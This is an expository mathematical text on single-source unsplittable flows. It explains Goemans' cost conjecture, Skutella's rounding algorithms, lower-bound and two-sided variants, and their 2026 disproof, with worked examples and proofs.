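Goemans alone made the conjecture, though he proved the theorem with Dinitz and Garg. Later papers trace the conjecture to the closing remarks of Skutella's paper on flows with costs, which cite a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000. In the acknowledgements, Skutella thanks Goemans for motivating the research by pointing out the conjecture. The journal received the manuscript in August 2000 and published it online in October 2001. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) places the conjecture after the theorem, stating that Goemans "subsequently conjectured" the version with costs.

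The name "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture" spread with Rybin's announcement on 22 July 2026, though he had already used it in his first prompt to ChatGPT. Zucker quotes the announcement in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*. It begins "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is false" and adds that the problem "was open for ~30 years". Two days later, Nikitas (2026) repeated the name and the age in the Greek edition of HuffPost, in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* ("ChatGPT brought down a 30-year-old mathematical conjecture"). Ramos and colleagues credit the conjecture to Goemans in their text, but the title of their Isabelle file has all three names.

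The three-author name fits the limit on loads, which comes from the theorem, but not the condition on cost. The figure of 30 years fits the problem that Kleinberg introduced in 1996. In July 2026, the theorem was 28 years old, counting from when the journal received Dinitz and colleagues' paper in July 1998, and the conjecture was about 26 and a half. The September 2025 version of *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs* (Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode, 2024) is more accurate in calling it a "25-year-old conjecture by Goemans".

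### Why the 1999 algorithm is not enough

The theorem guarantees that some unsplittable flow stays within the limit, but that flow may cost more than the fractional flow. For example, the four-vertex network from the previous section has shipments of 7 units to v and 4 units to w. Suppose the arc s → v costs 1 per unit and all other arcs are free. The fractional flow puts 3 units on this arc and costs 3. The unsplittable flow that the algorithm found in that section sends the whole shipment of 7 along the arc and costs 7.

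There is also a free plan, which sends the 7 units through u to v and the 4 units through u to w, avoiding s → v. The loads are 11 on s → u, 7 on u → v and 4 on u → w, within their limits of 15, 13 and 9.

The algorithm can find the free plan if it chooses other cycles. If its first walk goes from s through v to w, the first shift empties v → w instead of u → w, and t_2 moves back to the source through u. If the next walk also begins with s → v, the second shift empties that arc, and t_1 also moves back through u. So one could try to repair the algorithm by letting the costs decide which cycle to use.

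Skutella gives an example in which this cannot help. It has six terminals, with demands ε, ε, 1 − ε, 1 − ε, 1 and 1, where ε is a small positive number. Every arc has capacity 1. Two arcs cost 1 per unit of flow, and the rest are free. Only one fractional flow fits within the capacities, and it costs 2ε.

The 1999 algorithm first moves the four terminals with demands below 1 back to the source, and it has no real choice of route. For the two demands of size 1, it must shift flow around a cycle. Its rules permit only two cycles, each with four arcs, and the first shift always increases the flow on one of the costly arcs. A demand of size 1 is then routed along that arc, so the final cost is at least 1. With ε = 0.01, the fractional flow costs 0.02 and the algorithm's result at least 50 times as much. This factor grows without limit as ε shrinks.

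The proof of the integrality theorem avoids this difficulty by pushing flow around a loop in whichever direction doesn't raise the cost. The 1999 algorithm can't choose the direction this way, because it may raise loads only on singular arcs. If it reversed a shift to lower the cost, it could raise the load on an arc that several more shipments may still cross.

Skutella's example shows a limitation of one algorithm but does not disprove the conjecture, because a different method might still have found a low-cost unsplittable flow within the limit every time.

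### The same conjecture without costs

Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues state the conjecture in a form that does not mention costs. In a network without directed cycles, every fractional flow x is a convex combination of unsplittable flows that each respect the limit. In symbols, there are unsplittable flows y_1, …, y_r and weights λ_1, …, λ_r ≥ 0 that sum to 1, such that

x(a) = λ_1·y_1(a) + … + λ_r·y_r(a) and y_j(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max

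for every arc a and every j.

In the four-vertex network, three unsplittable flows are enough. Their loads, shown in the three columns below, all stay within the limit, and their weighted average is x.

| Arc | x | Limit | y_1, weight 2/14 | y_2, weight 5/14 | y_3, weight 7/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → u | 8 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| s → v | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| u → v | 6 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
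| u → w | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| v → w | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

On s → v, for example, the average is (2·7 + 5·0 + 7·4)/14 = 3. If this arc costs 1 per unit of flow and all other arcs are free, the three flows cost 7, 0 and 4, and y_2 is the zero-cost plan described above.

If the weights are read as probabilities, drawing y_j with probability λ_j gives every arc an average load of x(a), as randomized rounding does, but no draw exceeds the limit. This requires choosing the shipments' routes jointly. Suppose that shipments of 3, 3 and 2 travel from s to t over two parallel arcs and that x splits each shipment in half, so that both arcs carry 4 and the limit is 7. If a separate coin toss routes each shipment, all three end up on the same arc a quarter of the time, and that arc carries 8. If instead a single toss decides which arc gets both shipments of 3, and the shipment of 2 takes the other,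 the loads are always 6 and 2, and each arc still carries 4 on average.

### Why the two forms are equivalent

The equivalence holds for each fractional flow separately. We fix a fractional flow x in a network without directed cycles and call an unsplittable flow y admissible if y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max on every arc a. There are finitely many admissible flows, and the theorem guarantees at least one.

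Suppose first that x is a convex combination of admissible flows y_j with weights λ_j. For any costs c,

c(x) = λ_1·c(y_1) + … + λ_r·c(y_r).

An average cannot be smaller than all the numbers averaged, so at least one y_j with positive weight costs no more than x. This is Goemans' original form of the conjecture.

For the converse, suppose that for every choice of nonnegative costs, some admissible flow costs no more than x. Let K be the set of all convex combinations of admissible flows. We want to show that x lies in K. We start with a larger set U, which contains every list of loads z that is at least as large, on every arc, as some member of K.

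If x were not in U, a hyperplane would separate the two, because U is closed and convex. That is, there would be numbers c(a) such that

Σ c(a)·x(a) < Σ c(a)·z(a) for every z in U.

None of these numbers can be negative. If c(a) were negative for some arc a, we could take any z in U and raise z(a) as far as we like. The result would stay in U, but the sum on the right would eventually drop below the sum on the left. So the numbers c(a) are valid costs. Every admissible flow belongs to U and therefore has a higher cost than x. This contradicts our assumption, so x lies in U.

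By the definition of U, some convex combination z of admissible flows therefore satisfies z(a) ≤ x(a) on every arc. It remains to show that z = x. Both meet the same demands, so x − z is a circulation, meaning that inflow equals outflow at every vertex, and it has no negative loads.

In a network without directed cycles, such a circulation must be zero. If some arc carried a positive amount, flow would have to leave the vertex that arc enters along another arc, then leave the next vertex, and so on. Since there are finitely many vertices, this path would eventually revisit one, and the network would contain a directed cycle. So x − z is zero everywhere, and x is itself a convex combination of admissible flows.

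The last step fails when there are directed cycles. For example, suppose x sends a demand of 1 along a single arc from s to t, and also sends one unit from p to q and back, where p and q are two other vertices. An unsplittable flow sends the demand along s → t and does not use the cycle. No average of such flows can therefore reproduce the circulating unit, even though the flow along s → t costs no more than x.

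The convex-combination form ensures that if the fractional flow x leaves an arc empty, so does every flow with positive weight in the combination, since an average of nonnegative loads is zero only if each of those loads is zero. It also makes counterexamples easier to search for, because one only needs an x that is not a convex combination of admissible flows. A separating hyperplane then gives the costs.

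### What a fixed budget would have allowed

Suppose that a planner can spend at most B and wants the lowest congestion within that budget. If no demand exceeds any capacity, the congestion argument from the previous section carries over. Let α ≥ 1 now be the smallest factor by which one must multiply the capacities for a fractional flow of cost at most B to fit. Linear programming finds α and such a flow. The conjecture would then guarantee an unsplittable flow that costs at most B and has congestion at most 2α, which is within a factor of 2 of the best possible within budget. If the conjecture guaranteed only that this flow exists, the planner could compute α to estimate the best achievable congestion to within a factor of 2, but would need the polynomial-time version to find the routes in practice.

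Before Skutella, algorithms with constant guarantees could overspend. Kolliopoulos and Stein, for example, guaranteed a factor of 3 for congestion, at up to twice the budget. They could bring the cost as close to the budget as they liked, but only by accepting more congestion. Skutella was the first to keep strictly to the budget, at the price of weaker guarantees than those without costs:

| Guarantee | Costs ignored (Dinitz and colleagues) | Budget kept (Skutella) |
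|---|---|---|
| Congestion, relative to the best possible | 2 | 3 |
| Congestion when demands may exceed capacities | 5 | 5.83 |
| Rounds, if a fractional flow fits | 5 | 8 |
| Share of total demand in a single round | 22.6% | 12.5% |

In the last two rows, the right-hand column assumes that the fractional flow also stays within the budget, which covers all the rounds together. Skutella called it an interesting open problem whether the left-hand column is possible with costs.

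The conjecture would have closed only part of this gap. For demands of at most half the smallest capacity, the copying trick from the previous section works unchanged, because two copies of the network, each with half the flow, together cost as much as the original flow. These demands would take two rounds within the budget, instead of Skutella's four.

For larger demands, however, the argument for three rounds uses the sharper form of the theorem, in which all shipments on an arc except the largest add up to less than x(a). The conjecture as usually stated does not include this condition. Suppose an arc has capacity 1, so each of its three copies starts with a load of at most 1/3. The limit of 1/3 + 1 would allow two shipments of 0.6 on the same copy, which together exceed the capacity. Delivering everything in five rounds within the budget by this route would require the sharper form to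 hold with costs as well.

### Why people believed it

The conjecture was known to hold when all demands are equal. If every demand is 1, the strong form of the integrality theorem implies that x is a convex combination of unsplittable flows in which no load rises by 1 or more. The convex-combination form of Goemans' conjecture looks like a natural extension of this to demands of different sizes, with each load allowed to rise by at most the largest demand. Skutella proved the conjecture for the case where, of any two demands, the larger is a multiple of the smaller.

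Scheduling gave a second reason to believe the conjecture. In 1993, Shmoys and Tardos added costs to the scheduling result they had proved with Lenstra. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a schedule that costs no more than the fractional one, while each machine runs over by at most the length of the longest job. Cho and Wein point out that this result implies Goemans' conjecture for the two-layer networks that represent scheduling problems. Since the version without costs had turned out to hold for all networks, it was reasonable to expect the same of the version with costs.

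Ge and colleagues also write that the positive results made the conjecture appear plausible. But these results all relied on special demands or special networks, or allowed a larger overshoot. For general networks, no one had proved even the much weaker statement that one can preserve the cost with an overshoot of at most some constant multiple of d_max. As late as October 2025, Swamy and colleagues described this question as wide open and thought that a proof would be a breakthrough.

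## What could be proved by restricting or rounding the demands?

Goemans' conjecture is true when, of any two demands, the larger is a multiple of the smaller. Demands of 5, 15 and 60 qualify, but 2 and 3 do not. For such demands, Skutella gave an algorithm that turns any fractional flow x into an unsplittable flow that costs no more than x and adds less than d_max to every load. Kolliopoulos and Stein (2002), in *Approximation Algorithms for Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, gave a version of this result for demands whose ratios are powers of 2.

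### One size at a time

For equal demands, it was enough to round every capacity up to a multiple of the demand and apply the integrality theorem. Skutella does this once for each size of shipment, starting with the smallest:

1. Let δ be the smallest demand not yet routed. Set the capacity of each arc to its current load, rounded up to a multiple of δ.
2. Compute a cheapest flow within these capacities whose loads are all multiples of δ.
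3. For each terminal with demand δ, follow arcs that carry flow from s to the terminal. This is the shipment's final path. Subtract δ from the load on each of its arcs.
4. Go back to step 1 with what is left of the flow.

The integrality theorem applies in step 2 because every remaining demand is a multiple of δ. The old flow fits within the new capacities, so the cheapest flow costs no more than the old one. Since step 3 only fixes the route of existing flow, the total cost never rises.

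Suppose two parallel arcs run from s to t, one free and the other costing 1 per unit. The demands are 1, 2 and 4, and x puts 3.5 on each arc, at a cost of 3.5. Each pair in the table lists the free arc first.

| δ | Flow at the start of the round | Capacities | Cheapest flow in multiples of δ | Shipment sent | Total load on the free arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.5, 3.5) | (4, 4) | (4, 3) | 1, on the free arc | 4 |
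| 2 | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) | 2, on the free arc | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (4, 0) | 4, on the free arc | 7 |

The last column counts both the shipments already sent and the flow that remains. All three shipments end up on the free arc, whose load of 7 is below the limit of 3.5 + 4 = 7.5. The algorithm could also have sent the shipment of 1, the shipment of 2, or both along the costly arc, for a final cost of 1, 2 or 3, still less than 3.5.

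### Why the overshoots add up to less than d_max

Every round can raise the load on the same arc. If a round could add almost δ, the three rounds in the example could add almost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in total, well over d_max = 4. The proof has to show that the later rounds add less than these amounts.

Let δ_1 < δ_2 < … < δ_r be the different demand sizes, so δ_r = d_max. After the round for δ_(j−1), every remaining load is a multiple of δ_(j−1), and removing shipments of that size doesn't change this. The next round increases these loads to multiples of δ_j. Since δ_j is a multiple of δ_(j−1), a load that is not yet a multiple of δ_j is at least δ_(j−1) above the previous multiple of δ_j, so it rises by at most δ_j − δ_(j−1).

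In the first round, the loads can be any numbers. Let δ_0 be the smallest remainder that any load x(a) leaves on division by δ_1, ignoring loads that leave none. If no load leaves a remainder, let δ_0 = δ_1. Then the first round adds at most δ_1 − δ_0 to any arc. Over all rounds, the load on an arc rises by at most

(δ_1 − δ_0) + (δ_2 − δ_1) + … + (δ_r − δ_(r−1)) = d_max − δ_0,

because all the terms in between cancel. As δ_0 is positive, the overshoot is less than d_max. In the example δ_0 is 0.5, and the three rounds add 0.5, 1 and 2 to the free arc, exactly as much as the bound allows.

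Stopping the same sum earlier gives the sharper form of the 1999 theorem. If the largest shipment on an arc a has size δ_j, no later round sends anything over a, so the final load on a is at most x(a) + δ_j − δ_0. Subtracting the largest shipment, δ_j, shows that the other shipments on a add up to less than x(a). The sharper form therefore also holds with costs for these demands.

If all the loads x(a) are multiples of the smallest demand d_min, then δ_0 = d_min and the overshoot is at most d_max − d_min. No smaller bound is possible. The instance Dinitz and colleagues used to show that the allowance must be d_max has one shipment of size 1 and q shipments of size 1 − 1/q. Skutella points out that one can cut up the q smaller shipments so that the sizes divide one another. With pieces of size 1/q, the only sizes are 1 and 1/q, and some arc must still exceed its load by 1 − 1/q, which equals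 d_max − d_min.

The argument uses divisibility in two places. Without it, rounding up could add more than δ_j − δ_(j−1), and the integrality theorem might not apply. With demands of 2 and 3, for example, the first round would need a flow in multiples of 2 to deliver 3 units to one terminal, which is impossible. Ge and colleagues report that the 2026 counterexample has demands of 15, 10 and 15, which also fail the condition because 10 does not divide 15. Morell and Skutella later showed that when the demands do divide one another, one can also keep every load from falling by more than d_max.

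### Rounding arbitrary demands

In most networks, the demands don't divide one another, but one can round them until they do. Skutella rounds each demand d_i down to d̄_i, the nearest number of the form d_min·2^p, where p is a whole number, so every d_i is less than 2·d̄_i.

The fractional flow now delivers too much, so for each terminal t_i in turn, he removes the surplus of d_i − d̄_i units, always along the most expensive path to t_i that still carries flow. In a network without directed cycles, a computer can find such a path quickly. The algorithm for divisible demands then turns the remaining flow x̄ into paths P_1, …, P_k, and each shipment travels along its path at its full size d_i.

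This order of removal keeps the cost down. Routing the rounded demands costs no more than x̄:

Σ d̄_i·c(P_i) ≤ c(x̄).

Restoring the shipments to full size adds (d_i − d̄_i)·c(P_i) for each terminal. But every arc of P_i still carries flow in x̄, so P_i was available when Skutella removed flow for t_i, and he always removed the most expensive path. Each unit he removed therefore cost at least c(P_i), which gives

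Σ (d_i − d̄_i)·c(P_i) ≤ c(x) − c(x̄).

Adding the two lines shows that the unsplittable flow costs at most c(x).

Kolliopoulos and Stein had used almost the same method but rounded demands up to powers of 2. This can nearly double a demand, and the fractional flow has to grow to match before the algorithm can start. The larger flow can cost up to twice as much as x, so they guarantee a final cost of at most 2c(x).

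Rounding down avoids this loss in cost but not the loss in load. On any arc a, the rounded shipments other than the largest add up to at most x̄(a), which is at most x(a). At full size they may be almost twice as large. With the largest shipment included, the guarantee is

y(a) < 2·x(a) + d_max.

The algorithm can nearly double the load on an arc, so the factor of 2 is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose there are 100 shipments of size 1.99 and one of size 1, again with one free arc and one that costs 1 per unit. The fractional flow puts 100 on each arc. The algorithm rounds all demands down to 1 and removes the surplus of 99 from the costly arc, which leaves loads of 100 and 1. It then sends 100 of the 101 shipments along the free arc. If the small shipment takes the costly arc, the free arc carries 199 once the other shipments are restored to full size. Under Goemans' conjecture,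 the limit would be 101.99.

The algorithm moved the surplus from one arc to another. The result costs 1 instead of 100, which is far less than the conjecture requires. A better plan would send 51 of the large shipments along the free arc and everything else along the costly one. This would satisfy the conjecture, with loads of 101.49 and 98.51, but nothing in the algorithm favours such a compromise.

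Skutella could lower the factor by rounding more finely. If the permitted sizes are spaced by a factor of √2, no demand loses more than about 29 per cent. Such sizes don't all divide one another, but they fall into two groups that do, each spaced by a factor of 2. He splits the reduced flow between the groups and runs the algorithm on each. Both groups may leave one large shipment in excess on the same arc, so the guarantee becomes

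y(a) < √2·x(a) + (1 + 1/√2)·d_max,

or about 1.41·x(a) + 1.71·d_max. This is an improvement once x(a) is above about 1.2·d_max. The same argument works for more groups. With ten, the factor drops to about 1.07, but the other term grows to about 7.5·d_max.

### Congestion and rounds within a budget

These bounds lead to guarantees for Kleinberg's measures under his assumption that no demand exceeds any capacity. Let α again be the smallest factor that makes room for a fractional flow within the budget. Rounding this flow gives loads below

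2α·cap(a) + d_max ≤ 3α·cap(a),

so the congestion is within a factor of 3 of the best possible for that budget, the same factor that Kolliopoulos and Stein reached at up to twice the budget. If the demands divide one another, the first term is only α·cap(a) and the factor is 2, as it is without costs.

Skutella uses the copying trick of Dinitz and colleagues to deliver everything within the budget in eight rounds. The proof starts with a fractional flow that fits, with all numbers scaled so that the smallest capacity is 1. It splits this flow into one for the demands up to 1/2 and another for the larger demands. Each of these two flows gets four copies of the network, with a quarter of the flow in each copy.

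For the small demands, rounding gives a load of less than 2·cap(a)/4 + 1/2 on each copy of an arc a. This is at most cap(a), so four rounds are enough. The large demands are all rounded down to 1/2. An arc with capacity of at least 2 then carries at most 2·cap(a)/4 + 1 in each copy, which again fits. An arc with capacity below 2 starts with less than 1/2 in each copy, so all but one of the rounded shipments on it must add up to less than 1/2. Since each shipment has size 1/2, the arc carries at most one, and a single shipment always fits. Four rounds are therefore also enough for the large demands.

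Together, the copies cost as much as the original flow, and rounding does not increase the cost. Dividing the demands at 1/3 instead of 1/2 takes three rounds for the small demands and five for the rest, so the total number of rounds is the same.

Demands that divide one another need only four rounds within the budget. As before, two rounds are enough for the demands up to 1/2. The demands above 1/2 must all be equal, since a proper multiple of any of them would exceed 1, and equal demands take two rounds.

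When demands may exceed capacities, Skutella sends each shipment only over arcs with a capacity of at least d_i. He also sorts the shipments into classes, in each of which the largest size is at most β times the smallest, and rounds every demand in a class down to the same value. Each class then multiplies its own share of the load by at most β and leaves at most one shipment in excess. The excess shipments on an arc shrink by a factor of β from one class to the next, so their total stays within a fixed multiple of the capacity. The congestion comes to at most

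1 + 2β + 1/(β − 1)

times the smallest possible. The best choice is β = 1 + 1/√2, which gives 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

### How much better a fast algorithm could be

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can reduce these factors to 1. The limit of 3/2 for congestion, which follows from scheduling, holds even when no demand exceeds any capacity. The limit rises to 2 if the algorithm must also keep to a strict budget, according to a proof by Erlebach and Hall that Kolliopoulos (2005) cites in *Minimum-cost single-source 2-splittable flow*.

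The polynomial-time version of Goemans' conjecture would have matched that limit. Kolliopoulos called it an important open question whether one can reach a factor of 2 without overspending. At the time, researchers knew how to do this only for the two-layer networks that represent scheduling problems.

Skutella's limit for networks in which demands may exceed capacities is (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, and it holds even without costs. His proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes all its clauses hold. He turns the formula into a network with one large shipment of size 1 and, for each clause, a small shipment of size δ = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

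The large shipment passes through a row of forks, one for each variable. At each fork it takes either a "true" chain or a "false" chain of arcs with capacity 1, and the chain it leaves empty determines the variable's value. A small shipment leaves s along an arc of capacity δ and must cross one arc in a chain. It has one such arc to choose from for each variable setting that would satisfy its clause.

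If the formula can be satisfied, every small shipment can use an empty arc and the congestion is 1. Otherwise, some arc must be overloaded. If a small shipment shares an arc with the large one, that arc carries 1 + δ. If the large shipment leaves its chains, it must cross an arc of capacity δ and overloads it by a factor of 1/δ. Skutella chose δ to make both numbers equal, at about 1.618. An algorithm with a better guarantee could therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied. In directed networks, a variant of the construction needs only two shipments.

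This argument depends on arcs that are too narrow for the large shipment, so it doesn't apply under Kleinberg's assumption. None of these limits were evidence against the existence part of Goemans' conjecture, because they concern what a fast algorithm can find.

### Why a factor is not an allowance

On the narrowest arcs, which can carry just one shipment of size d_max, Skutella's factor for congestion is 3 and the conjecture's is 2. The bounds are much further apart on heavily loaded arcs. The table shows how much an arc may carry under each bound, in multiples of d_max.

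| Bound on y(a) | x(a) = 1 | x(a) = 10 | x(a) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans' conjecture | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Skutella, one group | 3 | 21 | 201 |
| Skutella, two groups | 3.1 | 15.8 | 143.1 |
| The same method, ten groups | 8.5 | 18.2 | 114.6 |

Suppose that every arc has room for at least 100 of the largest shipments and that a fractional flow fits. The 1999 theorem, which ignores costs, then gives a congestion of at most 1.01. Under Skutella's first bound, the cost stays within budget, but some arcs may carry about twice their capacity.

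Using more groups reduces the excess on busy arcs but increases it on quiet ones. For any fixed number of groups, the excess still grows in proportion to x(a). Choosing the number to suit the busiest arc still leaves an excess there that grows roughly with the square root of x(a)·d_max. Rounding the demands in this way therefore doesn't limit the excess to any fixed multiple of d_max, not even 1000·d_max, and doesn't settle the question that Swamy and colleagues called wide open.

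## Can loads be kept from falling as well as from rising?

Skutella's algorithm can almost empty an arc. In the example with 101 shipments, it cut the load on the costly arc from 100 to 1. The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem also allows this, because it only limits how far a load may rise. But a planner may also need to limit how far a load falls, for instance after promising a carrier a minimum amount of freight on some route.

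Morell and Skutella presented a mirror image of the 1999 theorem in 2020. In a network without directed cycles, every fractional flow x has an unsplittable flow y with

y(a) ≥ x(a) − d_max on every arc a.

One can replace d_max here by the largest shipment that could use a at all.

No smaller multiple of d_max would work. Suppose k terminals each need 1 unit, and the source has arcs to k + 1 intermediate vertices, each with an arc to every terminal. The fractional flow splits each shipment equally over the k + 1 routes, so every arc out of the source carries k/(k+1). An unsplittable flow sends each shipment along a single route, so it uses at most k of these arcs and leaves at least one empty. The load on that arc falls by k/(k+1), which approaches d_max = 1 as k grows.

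The theorem also shows that sending every shipment twice is enough to meet a strict minimum load of x(a) on every arc a, provided each x(a) is at least as large as any shipment that could use a. The doubled flow puts 2x(a) on each arc, and making it unsplittable removes at most x(a).

### Rerouting shipments off full arcs

The unmodified 1999 algorithm does not give this result. In an example by Morell and Skutella, one arc carries nearly all the flow for many terminals of demand 1. In each round, the algorithm reroutes a shipment and takes almost a full unit off this arc, so with enough terminals the load falls arbitrarily far below x(a). Morell and Skutella conclude that the 1999 techniques cannot be adapted to lower limits, but their example only shows that the unmodified algorithm fails. Traub and colleagues write that the algorithm can be adjusted to give such limits.

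Morell and Skutella instead adapt their one-page proof. Given an unsplittable flow y, an arc a is "full" if y(a) ≥ x(a). Shipment i is "releasable" at a vertex v if its path passes through v and every arc on that path from s to v is full. We may then reroute it from s to v along any path, and each arc a it leaves still carries at least x(a) − d_i. The condition applies to the old piece of the path, whereas in the proof for upper limits it applied to the new piece.

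The main lemma is that, for any unsplittable flow and any vertex, some sequence of these steps makes some shipment releasable at that vertex. We can then fill the arcs one at a time. Suppose an arc a from v to w is not full. No step can reduce its load, since steps only take shipments off full arcs. By the lemma, some sequence of steps makes a shipment releasable at w. If a is still not full, this shipment does not use it, so we can reroute it over a. We repeat this until a is full. From then on, its load cannot drop below x(a) − d_max, because a step takes at most one shipment off an arc, and only if the arc is full. Once every arc has been full at some point, all the lower limits hold.

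To prove the lemma, let X be the set of vertices where some shipment can eventually become releasable, and suppose X misses some vertex. As in the earlier proof, choose a flow y for which X is as small as possible, so that further steps leave X unchanged. Steps never reduce the flow out of X, because the piece of path that a shipment stops using lies inside X. Among such flows, we can therefore choose y to maximize the flow out of X.

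No arc can enter X. If one did, we could reroute a shipment along a path that leaves X and comes back over that arc, which would increase the flow out of X. So x and y both send exactly the total demand outside X across its boundary, and at least one arc a leaving X, from v to w, is full and carries some shipment i. If i became releasable at v, it would also be releasable at w, which is outside X, a contradiction.

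The lemma's assumption guarantees only that some shipment becomes releasable at v, not necessarily i. Suppose i's path to v contains arcs that are not full, and let b be the last of them. At some point a shipment j becomes releasable at v or at another vertex between b and v. We reroute j to that vertex along i's path, which adds load to b. Repeating this eventually fills b, and the last arc that is not full then lies closer to s. In the end every arc on the path is full, and i is releasable at v.

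### Both limits at once

The two theorems may give different unsplittable flows, one that respects the upper limits and another that respects the lower ones. When the demands divide one another, Morell and Skutella show that a single unsplittable flow can satisfy both sets of limits and cost no more than x.

The proof goes through the sizes in increasing order, as Skutella's does, but uses the strong form of the integrality theorem. Each round writes the current flow as a convex combination of flows in multiples of the next size, each of which rounds every load up or down to a nearest multiple. As in Skutella's proof, the changes add up to at most d_max, but the bound now holds in both directions. The result is a convex combination of unsplittable flows, so at least one of them costs no more than x.

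For arbitrary demands, they prove that some unsplittable flow satisfies

x(a)/2 − d_max ≤ y(a) ≤ 2x(a) + d_max on every arc a.

The method again rounds each demand down to d_min times a power of 2, but it removes the surplus more evenly. Each surplus is less than half of its demand, and the flow x/2 delivers half of every demand. The cut condition therefore implies that a flow delivering only the surpluses fits within x(a)/2 on every arc. Subtracting that flow from x leaves at least half the load on every arc. In the example with 101 shipments, this method removes at most 50 units from each arc, whereas Skutella's removes all 99 from the costly arc. But Skutella's guarantee on cost depended on removing the most expensive flow first, and this theorem gives no guarantee on cost.

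If x(a) is 100·d_max, the new load lies between 49·d_max and 201·d_max. On arcs with x(a) ≤ 2·d_max, the lower limit is zero or negative, so it has no effect.

### The two-sided conjecture

Morell and Skutella conjectured that these bounds can be much tighter. In a network without directed cycles, every fractional flow x should have an unsplittable flow y with

x(a) − d_max ≤ y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max on every arc a.

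The stronger version requires that, for any choice of costs, some such y costs no more than x. Equivalently, x is a convex combination of unsplittable flows that respect both limits.

| Statement | Limits on y(a) | Cost at most c(x) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem | x(a) + d_max above | not required | true |
| Lower-bound theorem | x(a) − d_max below | not required | true |
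| Two-sided conjecture, without costs | both | not required | false since August 2026 |
| Goemans' conjecture | x(a) + d_max above | required | false since July 2026 |
| Two-sided conjecture, with costs | both | required | false since July 2026 |

The version with costs would imply all the other statements in the table. The version without costs would imply the two theorems, but it would not obviously imply Goemans' conjecture, since it gives no control over which flow one gets.

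Lower limits are the reason for excluding directed cycles, since a path cannot reproduce flow that goes round a cycle. In the two-triangle example from the first section, every unsplittable flow falls short of some lower limit by an arbitrarily large multiple of d_max.

Traub and colleagues show that directed cycles also make it hard to find an unsplittable flow that meets given minimum loads, even if x is dropped. Their proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a directed network contains two paths, from p_1 to q_1 and from p_2 to q_2, with no vertex in common. They make p_1 the source, add an arc from q_1 to p_2, attach k terminals of demand 1 to q_2, and require a load of k on the new arc. If the two paths exist, all k units of demand can cross the arc. If not, no path from the source to a terminal can cross the arc, so its load is zero. An algorithm guaranteed to miss the required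 load by less than k whenever that load is achievable would therefore decide whether the two paths exist.

### Chairmen and carpools

Number theorists had studied a special case of the two-sided conjecture since the 1970s. Suppose m states form a union that needs a new chairman every year. In year j, state i is entitled to a share x_ij of the office, and the shares for each year add up to 1. Robert Tijdeman proved in 1973 that one can choose the chairmen so that, after every year, the number of chairmen each state has had differs from its total share so far by at most 1.

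In the weighted version, year j counts for d_j, as if some terms of office were longer than others. Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, proved that no state ever needs to be ahead or behind by more than

(1 − 1/(2m − 2))·d_max.

With two states, this is half the longest term. A simpler form of their algorithm keeps the difference within d_max. Each year it considers the states whose total share, including that year's, is at least what they have received. Among these it picks the state that would be first to fall behind by d_max if not chosen again.

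To turn the problem into a flow, we give each state its own path from s, with one vertex for each year and the last year first. The year-j vertex of every path has an arc to the terminal for year j, which has demand d_j. Because the later years branch off first, the arc into the vertex for year t carries exactly what the state receives in years 1 to t. Keeping every load within d_max of x(a) therefore keeps every state within d_max of its share at all times.

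The carpool problem adds the restriction that person i can drive on day j only if x_ij > 0, so someone who isn't travelling that day, and owes no share of the driving, cannot be the driver. We enforce this in the flow network by omitting the arcs that carry no flow. Liu and Reis conjectured that a bound of d_max still holds when days are weighted. The two-sided conjecture would also imply this. The best bound they could cite was the smaller of 2m·d_max and a constant times √(log n)·d_max, where n is the number of days.

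### Getting the costs for free, almost

In October 2025, Swamy and colleagues showed that if the two-sided conjecture without costs is true, then every fractional flow x in a network without directed cycles has an unsplittable flow that costs no more than x and keeps the load on every arc a within 2·d_max of x(a). An efficient algorithm for finding the flows in the version without costs would also give one for finding these flows.

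Their method has two steps:

1. Among all fractional flows whose loads differ from x by at most d_max on every arc, find a cheapest one, y*. This is a linear program.
2. Delete the arcs that y* leaves empty. Then use the version without costs to turn y* into an unsplittable flow z with every load within d_max of y*.

Each step changes each load by at most d_max, so the loads in z are within 2·d_max of those in x. The first step can only lower the cost, but the second does not take costs into account, and it is not obvious why it cannot raise the cost above c(x).

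Suppose shipments of 3, 3 and 2 can use two parallel arcs, one free and the other costing 1 per unit. Let x put 4 on each arc, at a cost of 4. With the free arc listed first, the cheapest flow within 3 of x is (7, 1), which costs 1. The unsplittable flows within 3 of (7, 1) are (8, 0), (6, 2) and (5, 3), and all of them cost less than 4. The flow (8, 0) differs from x by 4, which is more than d_max = 3 but less than 2·d_max = 6.

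The proof considers what happens if we move from y* a little way in the direction opposite to z. For a small ε > 0, let

ȳ = y* + ε(y* − z).

This is still a flow that meets the demands. None of its loads is negative if ε is small enough, because z only uses arcs on which y* is positive. Its loads differ from x by at most (1 + ε)·d_max, which is slightly too much for the first step. So we move back towards x by taking the weighted average

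ŷ = (ε·x + ȳ)/(1 + ε).

This brings the difference down to at most d_max. So ŷ was one of the flows available in the first step, and it costs at least as much as y*. Substituting the definition of ȳ gives

ŷ = y* + (ε/(1 + ε))·(x − z).

Since c(ŷ) ≥ c(y*), we have c(x) − c(z) ≥ 0, so z costs no more than x. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of x − z to y* would have produced a cheaper flow in the first step.

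One can also limit the search in the first step to differences of at most λ·d_max, for some λ between 0 and 1. The final loads are then within (1 + λ)·d_max of x, but the cost may rise to c(x)/λ. For example, with λ = 1/2 the loads are within 1.5·d_max of x, but the cost could be as high as 2c(x).

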